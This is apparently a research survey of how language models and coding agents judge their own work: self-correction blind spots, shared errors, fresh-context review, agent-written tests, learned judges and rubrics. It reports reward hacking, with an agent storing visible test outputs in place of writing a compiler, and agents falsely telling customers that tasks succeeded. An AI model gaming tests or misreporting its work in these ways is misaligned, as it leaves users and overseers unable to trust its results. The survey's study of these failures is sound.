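Accuracy here is the share of cases where the model reaches the right final answer despite the error. On the trivial questions, for example, the small reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B answered correctly in 90.6% of cases when the error was the user's and in 46.2% when the error was its own. Its blind spot was 1 − 0.462/0.906, or 49%. A blind spot of zero means the model corrects both kinds of error equally often, and a negative one means it corrects its own errors more often.

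Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Among closed models, it was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so these models usually had the knowledge they needed. Qwen3-32B, which can run with or without reasoning on the same weights, shows how large the effect can be. Without reasoning, it recovered from errors in its own output in 4.5% of cases. That rose to 79.3% with "Wait" added and 89.4% with reasoning switched on.

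Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In the common collections of example answers used to train non-reasoning models, the median example contains no words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait", "but" or "however". In two large collections written by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these collections reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Reasoning models generally had small or negative blind spots, although the 49% in the example above is an exception.

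Tsui also looked at activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, in two small models. The activations differed consistently depending on whether the error was the user's or the model's. Shifting them towards the pattern for a user's error made the models correct more of their own errors. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations in that direction, so it probably prompts corrections in some other way.

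Models overlooked inserted errors in their own turn, even though the errors came from elsewhere, but they did not rate another model's patch more favorably when it appeared there. This is probably because a request for a rating makes the model check the work, whereas nothing prompts a check when it is continuing its own answer. A user who states a wrong answer also implicitly asks for a response to it. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate who made the error from where the turn begins. Part of the 64.5% may therefore reflect the lack of a prompt to check rather than leniency during a check.

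A revised version of the paper tests errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When Tsui put these errors in a user's message, so that they appeared to be someone else's, models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and data. Tsui treats this as the minimum share that the models had the knowledge to catch, and says that the 64.5% does not estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in use. The models may have missed some of the other errors because they did not look closely, but many of the misses are what one would expect if the models did not know better.

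### Errors that copies of a model share

A model that misreads a requirement while writing code may well misread it again when reviewing the code, and so approve the result. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) measured how consistently models apply a concept when producing an output and when judging it. They had a model produce something with a given property, then asked the same model in a second call whether the output had that property. In one case, a Gemini 2.5 model listed attributes of the six-yard line on a football pitch and then denied that the line had all of them.

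The study covered 3,951 such pairs from ten models and twelve kinds of test. Mancoridis and Hitzig scored agreement so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This adjustment matters because two judges that each approve 90% of work at random will agree 82% of the time. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) evaluated 21 judge models on about 541,000 judgments in *Reliability without Validity* and also concluded that uncorrected agreement overstates a judge's ability to tell good answers from bad. In the paired tests, average agreement was 0.89 when the model had to give a valid example of a concept, but 0.58 when it had to give a right answer for a wrong reason. On that second test, GPT-4o scored 1.00 and GPT-5 scored −0.05.

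A model's checks need some consistency to be informative, but consistency does not make them accurate. Mancoridis and Hitzig also measured how often each model repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of them, even after adjusting for accuracy on medical exam questions. A 0.1 increase in consistency was associated with about 1.12 times the odds of repeating a mistake (p = 0.036).

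This only weakly supports the idea that missing knowledge explains lenient self-review. The comparison covers just ten models, and the pattern disappears within any one model (p = 0.66). A model did not repeat the most mistakes on the concepts it applied most consistently. An agent checking its own work is a single model, so the within-model result is more relevant. Mancoridis and Hitzig also note that their measure may partly capture a general tendency to say yes.

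Asking a model the same question many times shows shared errors more directly. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from models in the GPT-4.1 family. The answers were collected by 53 people on a graduate course, who each asked every question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition.

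On GPQA, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the sets of 50 answers, and 48% of those repeated answers were wrong. On 28% of the questions, it was confidently wrong for every person who asked, even though people had written their own prompts. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached 80% agreement in 62% of its sets, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Agreement still correlated positively with correctness for every model on both question sets, but it was least informative for GPT-4.1, the model that agreed with itself most on GPQA.

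*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026), which reanalyses these data, cautions that the runs for each question combine different people's prompts and that nobody recorded the exact model version. Ding had partly addressed these problems by repeating 48 of the questions with one prompt and a recorded version. GPT-4.1 again reached 80% agreement on 81% of them, but its majority answer was right on only 48%. Not all of the agreement reflects shared beliefs about science, because the position of an option also affects the choice. When Ding shuffled the four options, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content on only 56% of the questions. A few of the answer keys may also be wrong.

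Repeated votes help less when the reviews make the same mistakes. Suppose a model reviews 100 incorrect patches and misses 30 on average. If each review independently has a 30% chance of missing any given patch, a majority vote of five reviews misses about 16 patches, and a vote of 51 misses fewer than one.

Suppose instead that 30 of the patches depend on a misreading that every review repeats, while every review catches the errors in the other 70. A vote of five reviews then misses 30 patches, as does a vote of 51. A single review misses 30% in both situations, so we cannot tell from that figure alone whether more votes would help. Voting can even make detection worse. If each review has a 10% chance of noticing the misreading, a majority of five will notice it less than 1% of the time, because four approvals outvote a single correct objection.

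A judge from another company may also share some of these errors. Ding compared GPT-4.1's wrong answers with those of three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them (67%, compared with 31% expected by chance). With Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 questions both missed (71%, compared with 38%). With Claude Opus 4.7, it did so on 6 of 12, which is too few to rule out chance. Faulty answer keys could also produce these matches, because two models that give the right answer would both be marked wrong.

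### Own patches and other models' patches

Kaddour and colleagues gave their reviewers a fresh context, so self-attribution bias cannot be the main cause of the overconfidence they found. Self-preference, the tendency to favour one's own output over that of other people or models, can still occur in a fresh context. It affects how a model compares different pieces of work, whereas self-attribution bias changes its rating of the same piece. Self-preference can also be justified, because a stronger model's answers may be better.

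To test for self-preference, Kaddour and colleagues compared each reviewer's estimates for its own model's patches with its estimates for patches by other companies' models. GPT-5.2-Codex put the chance of success 23 percentage points higher for its own patches (p = 0.001), while Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. The reviewers were overconfident in every condition, so self-preference cannot be the general explanation for their overconfidence.

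Part of this preference for GPT's patches was deserved. GPT's success rate was 8 to 13 points higher than the other two models', so an accurate judge would have rated its patches higher by about that much. Both reviewers gave them a larger advantage. GPT's failed patches may have looked more convincing than the other models' failed patches to both Gemini and GPT, as the plausibility explanation would predict, but the study did not test this directly.

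A finished solution can draw attention away from a known difficulty, as with the failed patch that raised an estimate from 45% to 82%. The task was to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before there was a patch, the estimating agent identified the main risk as not knowing the exact name Chromium, the underlying browser engine, uses for the setting. The agent that saw the patch listed what the code added and judged the logic sound.

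When a reviewer approves a bad patch, it is hard to tell whether the model lacked the knowledge to recognize the error or was misled because the patch looked plausible. Sometimes changing the reviewer's instructions reveals which. In the OpenLibrary case, the reviewer told to look for bugs found the error that the ordinary reviewer had missed, so the model did not lack the knowledge.

The bug-finding instruction also reduced agreement between models. Before the work began, all three made the same prediction on 87% of the tasks, and 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When they reviewed finished patches with the instruction to look for bugs, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those. Most attempts failed, so reviewers that predict failure more often will be right more often even if they cannot tell good patches from bad, and the improvement therefore does not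 prove that the models found more real bugs.

### What a review in a fresh context achieved

Starting a new conversation, the obvious remedy for self-attribution bias, has shown only a small measured benefit. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 pieces of work: ten Python functions, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts. Five errors were then inserted into each piece, 150 in total. The same model reviewed the work three times under each of four conditions.

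The table gives the average results. Precision is the share of reported problems that matched an inserted error, and recall is the share of inserted errors found. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high.

| What the reviewer had | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the finished work, in a fresh context | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| The full conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
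| The original request and the finished work, in a fresh context | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| The full conversation and a first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The fresh review clearly beat only the second review in the same conversation (p = 0.004). It beat a single review in the same conversation by 1.5 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.26). It reported fewer false problems but found slightly fewer of the inserted errors. Every kind of review missed more than 70% of the inserted errors.

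The paper's first version claimed that the fresh context clearly outperformed all three alternatives, but Song withdrew part of that claim after re-examining the records. The first version's statistical tests covered only the first of the three runs, which was the only one where the fresh review came first. Song also excluded one run of the single review in the full conversation because 92% of its reported findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so nobody could confirm that they were the model's unedited output. With that run included, all three comparisons would have been statistically significant. The remaining comparison is also flawed because the two kinds of review were in different languages.

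This experiment is also a poor test of self-attribution bias because the errors were inserted rather than made by the model, and Khullar and colleagues found little inflation for work that the judge had not produced. A fresh context might therefore help more with a model's own mistakes than it did here. But a model's own mistakes are also the ones it is most likely to lack the knowledge to recognize, as Tsui's results for natural errors suggest.

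### Why one fresh-context judge scored 0.99 and others close to chance

The AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, but only 0.51 to 0.58 for reviewers of finished patches on SWE-bench Pro. In both experiments, a model read a patch by the same model in a fresh context and could not run it. The tasks and patches were very different, though, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

| | Khullar and colleagues | Kaddour and colleagues |
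|---|---|---|
| Tasks | SWE-bench issues that Llama 70B had failed to solve | 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro |
| How the model wrote the patch | In a single pass | In an agent run of up to about 15 minutes |
| What the judge saw | The issue and the patch | The issue, the patch and the whole patched repository |
| AUROC in a fresh context | 0.99 | 0.51 to 0.58 |

The judges on SWE-bench Pro could search the repository and read the surrounding code, so a lack of information does not explain their lower scores. A more likely explanation is that the patches are harder to judge. A model that writes a patch in one pass cannot go back and repair it, so some failures will probably be obvious to a careful reader. An agent that works for many steps can remove obvious faults, and the failures that remain are more likely to look like successes. SWE-bench Pro patches are also fairly large, which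 makes errors harder to spot.

The choice of tasks may also have raised the 0.99. Khullar and colleagues kept issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, which can change the mix of easy and hard judgments. SWE-bench issues also come from public projects, so a judge's training data might have included some of the accepted fixes. The researchers did not test either possibility.

Chance and faulty tests explain much less of the gap. The confidence intervals for GPT and Claude on SWE-bench Pro go no higher than 0.70, and even the extreme correction for broken tests leaves every model's score below that.

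The drop from 0.99 to 0.89 is therefore more informative than the 0.99 itself, because it comes from changing only where the patch appeared. Moving a review to a fresh context can restore the accuracy that a model loses when it judges work in its own turn. But on patches like those from SWE-bench Pro, reviewers in a fresh context were already close to chance, so the move alone would give a developer scores that barely separate good patches from bad.

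## How much do the tests an agent writes for itself show?

A plausible-looking patch can mislead a reviewer who only reads it. A test result doesn't depend on how the patch looks, because the program either returns the expected value or it doesn't. But when an agent writes the test, the model that wrote the code also chooses the input and the expected output, so what the result shows about the work depends on those choices.

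### A misreading that passes its own test

Suppose a user asks an agent for a function that returns the top 10% of a shop's customers by spending, and the agent misreads this as the top 10 customers. It writes a function that sorts the customers and returns the first 10, then a test with 250 customers that expects 10 names. The test passes, but the function should have returned 25 names, which is 10% of 250.

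The test would have failed if the function had crashed or returned 11 names, so it checked whether the code did what the agent intended, but not whether the agent had understood the task. Checking that would require an expected number from another source, such as an example in the task description or a test written by the project's developers. The input matters too. With 100 customers, both readings give 10 names, so even a test written by someone who understood the task would have passed.

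In *REAgent*, Kuang, Tao and colleagues (2026) describe an agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2 that had to fix how Django, a web framework, handles compressed files ending in ".Z". The fix depended on the name that a Python library function gives to this kind of compression. The task description did not include this name. The agent assumed it was "Z", and its patch was wrong. A test with "Z" written in by hand would have passed despite the mistake, but one that called the library function on a file name ending in ".Z" would have exposed it, because the function would have returned the correct name, which the agent did not know.

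Agents often have to guess in this way. Kuang and colleagues cite earlier work that found more than 70% of issue reports lack essential information, such as steps to reproduce the problem or criteria for a successful fix.

### How often the tests are correct

Researchers can check whether a generated test is correct by running it on code they already know to be right or wrong. A test for a bug should fail on the original code and pass once the official fix is in place. Kuang and colleagues counted a test script as correct only if its bug tests did this and its other tests, which guard existing behaviour, passed on both versions. They used DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus on 100 tasks from each of three benchmarks. When they simply asked the models for tests, about 13% of the scripts were correct.

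The paper's system, REAgent, has the model search the code and write a structured statement of what the fix must do. The model then writes a patch and ten test scripts based on that statement. If the patch fails any of the scripts, the model looks for conflicts, omissions and ambiguities in the statement, revises it and tries again. According to the paper's text, an average of 23% of the scripts were correct after one round and 46% after four, although the figures in its table average 22% and 44%. After four rounds, the share ranged from 31% for DeepSeek on SWE-bench Pro to 56% for Qwen on SWE-bench Lite, another set of bug reports.

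This improvement suggests that many wrong tests come from an unclear idea of the task. But the later rounds also repair the tests, so the figures don't show how much of the gain comes from better requirements. Even after four rounds, more than half of the scripts were wrong on average.

*SWE-Mutation* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found similarly low rates when seven models wrote test suites from scratch for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. With a plain command-line scaffold, 8% to 30% of the suites failed on the original bug and passed on the official fix, depending on the model. With Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, 19% to 40% did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest rate with both scaffolds. Its suites ran without compilation errors in at least 96% of tasks, so most of its failures came from what the tests checked or expected.

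These measures are strict because one wrong expectation can make a whole suite count as a failure. All seven models date from 2025, and newer ones may well write better tests.

### Whether the tests catch realistic faults

An agent needs tests that catch the mistakes in its own attempted fix, and these mistakes may differ from the original bug. Sun and colleagues therefore measured how well the suites caught mutants, which are copies of the correct code with a deliberate error. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 inserted errors that resemble common mistakes. For example, code that should process a batch when it reaches 50 items might do so only when it has more than 50. Tests with 10 and 60 items would both pass despite the error. Every mutant had to fail at least one of the benchmark's own tests, so a good suite could have caught it.

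With the plain scaffold, the models' suites caught 39.8% of these mutants on average, ranging from 25.6% for GPT-oss-120B to 63.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They caught 71.0% of simpler mutants that a program made by applying fixed rules. Tests that do well against simple artificial errors may therefore miss many of the errors an agent is likely to make.

Sun and colleagues kept only mutants that had slipped past more than three of ten generated test suites. These are harder to catch than ordinary mistakes, so the 39.8% does not estimate how many real errors an agent's tests would catch. But some of the catches may be false alarms. The paper's definition of the catch rate does not mention whether a suite must accept the correct code, and a suite that rejects everything would catch every mutant. By a rough calculation from the published figures, at least two fifths of the catches by Sonnet 4.5's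 suites came from suites that had failed to tell the original bug from its fix.

Coverage, the share of the code that runs during the tests, is a common measure of a test suite but poor evidence that the suite would catch an error. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* reports that some suites reached 100% coverage but caught only 4% of mutants, which are copies of the code with small errors deliberately added. Coverage can also fall when a program is edited without changing its behaviour. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026), generated tests covered 79.3% of the lines in unmodified programs, but coverage and pass rates fell after such edits. The paper concludes that the models respond mainly to how much the text of the code has changed, and fail to reason about what the change means.

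Sun and colleagues also compared how many SWE-bench Verified tasks models solved with their own tests and with human-written ones. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 63.8% with its own tests and 81.6% with the human-written ones, while GPT-4.1 solved 37.6% and 51.2%. Sun and colleagues conclude that poor tests severely limit the models. But the human-written tests appear to be the ones the benchmark uses for grading, so the models could revise their code until it passed the grading tests. Huang and colleagues had found a similar problem in early self-correction experiments that relied on the answer key. Good tests from an independent source would probably help less than these figures suggest.

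### Whether writing tests helps to solve the task

If agents' tests are often wrong, writing more of them may not help agents solve more tasks. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, studied this in 5,000 runs by six models on SWE-bench Verified, using a plain scaffold. In 3,000 of these runs, the prompt recommended testing edge cases but left the model to decide whether and how to test. In those runs, models that wrote tests more often did not solve more tasks.

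| Model | Tasks with a new test file | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 wrote new test files only 2.4% of the time but solved more tasks than Kimi K2 Thinking, which almost always wrote them. The models differ in many other ways, and GPT-5.2 may simply write better patches, so this comparison does not show that tests are useless. GPT-5.2 may also have checked its work more often than the 2.4% suggests, because Chen and colleagues counted only new test files, not short checks typed directly into the command line or runs of the project's existing tests.

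Comparing solved and unsolved tasks for the same model doesn't settle the matter either. Across the models, agents that wrote test files ran them an average of 6.45 times on tasks they failed and 4.82 times on tasks they solved, probably because agents keep testing when a task is going badly.

The test files often contained few checks that could fail automatically. An assertion raises an error if a condition is false, whereas a print statement only displays a value, which can reveal a problem if the agent notices that it is wrong. On tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 solved, its test files contained an average of 5 assertions and 20 statements that printed values from the running program. These print statements outnumbered assertions for all five models that wrote enough tests to compare.

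Chen and colleagues then reran the same 500 tasks on four models with changed prompts. They told two models to write at least one new test file and the other two not to write any.

| Model | New instruction | Tasks where the agent changed as instructed | Tasks solved before and after | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359 → 359 | 0.0 (−2.8 to 2.8) |
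| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371 → 366 | −1.0 (−3.4 to 1.4) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Do not write tests | 68.0% | 317 → 304 | −2.6 (−6.4 to 1.2) |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Do not write tests | 74.6% | 300 → 291 | −1.8 (−5.8 to 2.2) |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The instructions had a clearer effect on how many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) the models used. Kimi used 49.0% fewer input tokens per task when told not to write tests, and DeepSeek used 32.9% fewer. GPT-5.2 produced 19.8% more output when told to write them.

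Changing the instruction while keeping the model and tasks the same gives better evidence about cause than comparing different models. The results make a large effect from writing new test files unlikely under this scaffold, but they don't rule out a small one. The intervals allow for a loss of about 6 points when Kimi and DeepSeek stopped writing tests, and both models solved slightly fewer tasks.

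The design has other limits. Chen and colleagues ran each prompt only once per task, so they could not separate the effect of the instruction from ordinary variation between runs. With the new prompt, GPT-5.2 solved 27 tasks that it had previously failed and failed 27 that it had previously solved. Some of those results would probably have changed even if it had repeated the tasks with the old prompt. The original runs of Gemini, Kimi and DeepSeek also used earlier releases of the scaffold than their new runs did. Agents could still run existing tests and check values from the command line, so the experiment estimates what new test files add to those other checks, not how well an agent would do if it never ran its code.

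### What passing tests miss when someone else writes them

If agents failed only because they misread requirements, they would do well with correct tests written by someone else. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a detailed specification and a set of correct tests for each of 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for a simple data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could run these visible tests as often as they liked. The researchers graded the programs on held-out tests, which the agents never saw.

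The visible tests mostly check one feature at a time, while the held-out tests combine features. In a database task, for example, the visible tests separately check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and a held-out test can require all three in one query. The specification covers these combinations, and a reference program passes both sets of tests. Zhao and colleagues measured the gap by subtracting the held-out pass rate from the visible pass rate.

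Most agents scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, but their scores on the held-out tests varied widely. With Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, the gap between the two scores was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on the search method used to choose which version of the program to develop further. Stronger models generally had smaller gaps, but every model had some gap.

The gap also grew with the size of the task, measured by the number of lines in the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. For every tenfold increase in size, the 90th percentile of the gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, rose by 27 or 28 points (the paper gives both figures). These figures describe the runs with the largest gaps, but Zhao and colleagues report that the average gap grew as well.

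Program size predicts the gap only roughly, with an R² of 0.21. The long tasks also differ from the short ones in other ways. They include compilers and databases, and they are all in C or Go, whereas most of the short ones are in Python. The results therefore don't show how much the gap would grow if an agent built a larger program of the same kind.

Zhao and colleagues call the gap reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving what the measure is meant to capture. In the clearest example, OpenAI's Codex agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table instead of writing a C compiler. The result passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, each feature worked alone but not with the others, as in a database that passed every visible test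 but only 35% of the held-out ones. Combining features is harder than making each one work alone, so an agent that didn't try to game the tests would probably still have some gap.

Adding tests of combined features to the visible set had mixed results. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task, but that task has only 11 held-out tests, so each test is worth about 9 points. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and barely changed on several others. The agents already had the full specification and a terminal, so they could have written combined tests themselves. The remaining gaps suggest that they rarely did, or that the tests they wrote rarely helped enough.

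Even a large set of tests can leave out a whole kind of requirement. Zhao and colleagues also tested a 186,000-line C compiler written by Claude Opus 4.6 under human supervision. The compiler had passed all of the tests its developers used, a well-known suite of more than 900 C programs. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Almost all the additional failures involved invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that calls a function with too many arguments. The developers' suite contained only valid programs, so passing it gave no evidence about how the compiler treated invalid ones.

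### Why terminal agents still gain from their checks

A check with these weaknesses can still lead to many repairs, even though passing it is poor evidence that the work is correct. The terminal agents that Luo and colleagues studied repaired enough of the errors they caught to raise their success rate by an average of 25.4 points after their first complete attempt, but the errors they missed made a pass unreliable.

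Luo and colleagues also counted checks other than new test files, such as inspecting output files, querying the state of the system and running the program on realistic inputs. In many of these checks, something other than the agent supplied the expected result. When the script misread a database address, for example, the database program reported that no such database existed. The agent had chosen the address to try, but it did not have to predict the right answer to learn that something was wrong. Reproducing a reported bug works similarly if the report describes what should happen, as does running a project's existing tests, because the developers wrote the expected results.

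This may also explain why writing new test files made so little difference on SWE-bench Verified. Those tasks come from established projects that already have many tests, so an agent can get useful feedback without writing new ones. A terminal task may start with no tests, so the agent's own checks probably help more there. But Luo and colleagues did not stop any agent from checking. To measure how much the checks help, researchers would have to compare these runs with runs in which the agent could keep editing but could not run anything.

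## How do executed checks compare with learned judges?

Running a test suite on a patch shows how many tests pass, while a learned judge gives the patch a score, usually between 0 and 1.

Suppose an agent writes three patches for one bug, and each is run against ten tests. Patches A and B each pass seven tests, and patch C passes eight, so C ranks first and A and B tie. A learned judge that reads the patches without seeing them run might score A 0.9, B 0.6 and C 0.3, which separates all three but ranks A first.

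Researchers who compare executed checks with learned judges usually have one model do the work and another judge it. An agent judging its own work may therefore do worse than their results suggest, because of self-attribution bias and because it may repeat its errors when judging.

### Choosing among 26 attempts

Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *R2E-Gym*. They trained a coding agent, ran it 26 times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and then used different checks to choose one patch per task.

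The executed check used a second agent, trained to study the project's existing tests and write ten new ones for the reported bug. A patch earned one point for each new test it passed, but only if no other patch did better on the existing tests. The learned judge was a smaller model fine-tuned on correct and incorrect trajectories to answer whether the work was correct. The judge's score was the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

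| How the patch was chosen | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Single attempt, no choice | 34.4% |
| Learned judge | 42.8% |
| Tests | 43.7% |
| Tests and judge combined | 51.0% |
| Perfect choice among the 26 | 64.4% |

The tests and the judge did about equally well. Their separate gains over a single attempt, 9.3 and 8.4 points, differ by only four or five tasks. Together they gained 16.6 points, nearly the sum of the two, which suggests that they went wrong on largely different tasks.

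On most tasks, fewer than 20% of the generated tests gave different results for the top-ranked correct and incorrect patches. Many tests passed even on the original buggy code, and many failed on the official fix, mainly because of errors in the tests. On a small share of tasks, up to 10% of the tests were what Jain and colleagues call toxic, meaning they passed incorrect patches and failed correct ones.

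The judge depended heavily on the trajectory. When Jain and colleagues trained a judge on the final patch alone, its choices solved only 37.6% of tasks, 5.2 points lower than with the trajectory, although the patch alone determines whether the code works. They conclude that the judge relies on the agent's stated reasoning. In one example, the judge wrongly accepted a failed attempt on SymPy, a mathematics library, and the passages with the highest attention weights were the agent's own claims that the fix worked and covered edge cases. However, a trajectory also contains error messages and test output, which are legitimate evidence, so the 5.2-point drop doesn't show how much the judge relied on the agent's claims.

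The combined method first uses the judge to make a shortlist of its highest-scoring patches. It then ranks these by

combined score = new tests passed + judge's score.

As before, a patch earns points for new tests only if no other patch does better on the existing ones. The judge's score is at most 1, so it mainly breaks ties. In the example with three patches, if all three make the shortlist and do equally well on the existing tests, C (8.3) beats A (7.9) and B (7.6). If the shortlist has only two places, C drops out and A wins. The shortlist can keep a toxic test from promoting a patch that the judge rates poorly. Without the shortlist, the combined method solved 49.8% of tasks instead of 51.0%.

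More than half of the improvement from adding tests to the judge came from the project's existing tests. Using the judge with only those tests solved 47.4% of tasks, and adding the agent's newly written tests raised that by 3.6 points.

### Why a good ranking is not enough

An agent that has produced only one piece of work has to decide whether that work is good enough, so the size of a score matters as well as how it ranks against other scores.

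Suppose a judge scores two patches for each of two tasks. It gives the correct patch 0.9 and the incorrect one 0.8 on the first task, then 0.4 and 0.3 on the second. It chooses the correct patch both times, but with a pass mark of 0.5, it would accept the incorrect patch on the first task and reject the correct one on the second. Its AUROC over all four patches is 0.75.

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case of this. Two judges seemed equally good at choosing among attempts, raising the share of tasks solved by 4.7 and 4.5 points. But their AUROCs differed by 0.095, and one had about three times the calibration error of the other. When the judges' scores were used as rewards to train an agent, the agent improved steadily with the better-calibrated judge, but training eventually collapsed with the other. The experiment compared only two judges, which differed in both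 AUROC and calibration, so it cannot show which mattered more.

A judge's training data can affect its calibration much more than its choices. Shum and colleagues trained judges on different mixes of successful and failed trajectories, then had each judge choose among 32 attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max. The judge trained on two successes for every failure chose attempts that solved 71.0% of tasks, and its expected calibration error was 0.121. The judge trained on one success for every four failures chose attempts that solved 71.8%, but its calibration error was 0.299. A developer who looked only at tasks solved would have picked the second judge, even though its scores are a worse guide to whether a single patch is correct.

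The amount of training data also mattered. A judge trained on 500 examples had a calibration error of 0.481, seven times that of a judge trained on 100,000. Judges trained on fewer than 5,000 examples sometimes made worse choices when they had more attempts to choose from, because a single incorrect patch with a high enough score is chosen over the correct ones.

Learned judges of this kind still depend on tests. Shum and colleagues labelled the training trajectories by running tests, so the judge learned to predict test results. If the tests wrongly reject valid patches or accept incomplete ones, the judge can learn the same mistakes.

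### Checklists based on the code

A judge can also score a patch against a rubric, a list of specific criteria. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 explore each repository and write a rubric before any grading. The criteria covered which files to change, what the task required, whether the patch avoided shortcuts such as weakening tests, and how the code should behave when run. Each criterion had a weight from 1 to 3. GPT-5 then marked each one as met or unmet, and the patch's score was the weighted share of criteria it met.

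They compared the rubrics with other ways of choosing among 16 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each of two Qwen models solved.

| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6 | 39.6 |
| Most similar to the other attempts | 33.2 | 47.6 |
| Tests written by Sonnet 4.5 | 33.6 | 49.0 |
| Most similar to a patch by Sonnet 4.5 | 35.0 | 49.6 |
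| Direct score from GPT-5 | 37.1 | 50.2 |
| Rubric | 40.6 | 54.2 |
| Perfect choice | 51.4 | 65.6 |

The rubric did better than the generated tests by 7.0 points for one model and 5.2 for the other. But the comparison left out the project's existing tests, which had helped so much in R2E-Gym, so it doesn't show that a rubric beats a full test suite. Raghavendra and colleagues also found that combining rubrics with generated tests could work better than either alone, which fits the earlier result for hybrids.

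Sonnet 4.5 wrote better rubrics when it could explore the repository. When it saw only the problem description, the solve rate with its rubrics was 4.0 points lower for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 points lower for Qwen3-Coder. A typical criterion written without the code was that the patch should target the right code paths, while one written with the code named the class and method to change, which leaves the judge much less to interpret.

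The rubric scores for Qwen3-32B's patches had an AUROC of 0.886 against the benchmark's tests. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers did much worse on finished patches, but those reviewers judged patches by their own model on a harder benchmark. Raghavendra and colleagues used two much stronger models to judge a weaker one, whose failures were probably easier to recognise. Rubric scores from an agent that writes a rubric for its own work would probably have a lower AUROC, because the agent's misreading of the task could end up in the rubric too.

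Rubrics can also catch problems that tests miss. One task was to fix a crash in Matplotlib, a plotting library, that occurred when the program passed an empty value in place of a renderer, the component that draws a figure. Qwen3-32B's patch returned an empty box whenever the renderer was missing. The patch stopped the crash and passed the benchmark's tests but scored poorly on the rubric.

For patches that passed the tests but had low rubric scores, GPT-5 classed 54% of the failed criteria as substantive, for example because the patch missed a root cause or edge case. It classed the other 46% as low-value, often because they demanded one particular fix. This split is only a rough guide because GPT-5 had also graded the patches.

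### Failed runs that sound successful

A false success can be particularly hard for a judge that reads the trajectory to detect, because the agent has already claimed that the work is done. For example, an agent might tell a customer that it has issued a refund when the database contains no refund. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani studied false successes in 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, where agents running on eight models handle simulated customer-service requests. The benchmark determines whether a run succeeded by comparing the final state with the state the task requires.

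Advani sorted the 1,730 failed runs by searching the agent's last message for set phrases. A message with "successfully" or "all set" counted as a claim of success, while "I cannot" or a transfer to a human counted as an admission of failure. This gave 616 false successes and 753 honest failures. The other 361 runs had both kinds of phrase or neither, so Advani labeled them ambiguous. A person checked 200 labels and agreed with 91.5% of them.

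False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks. The simulated customer in the telecom tasks can also check the state, which may discourage or correct false claims. But telecom had only 15 false successes and was the only domain where the customer could check the state, so some other difference between the tasks could explain the low rate.

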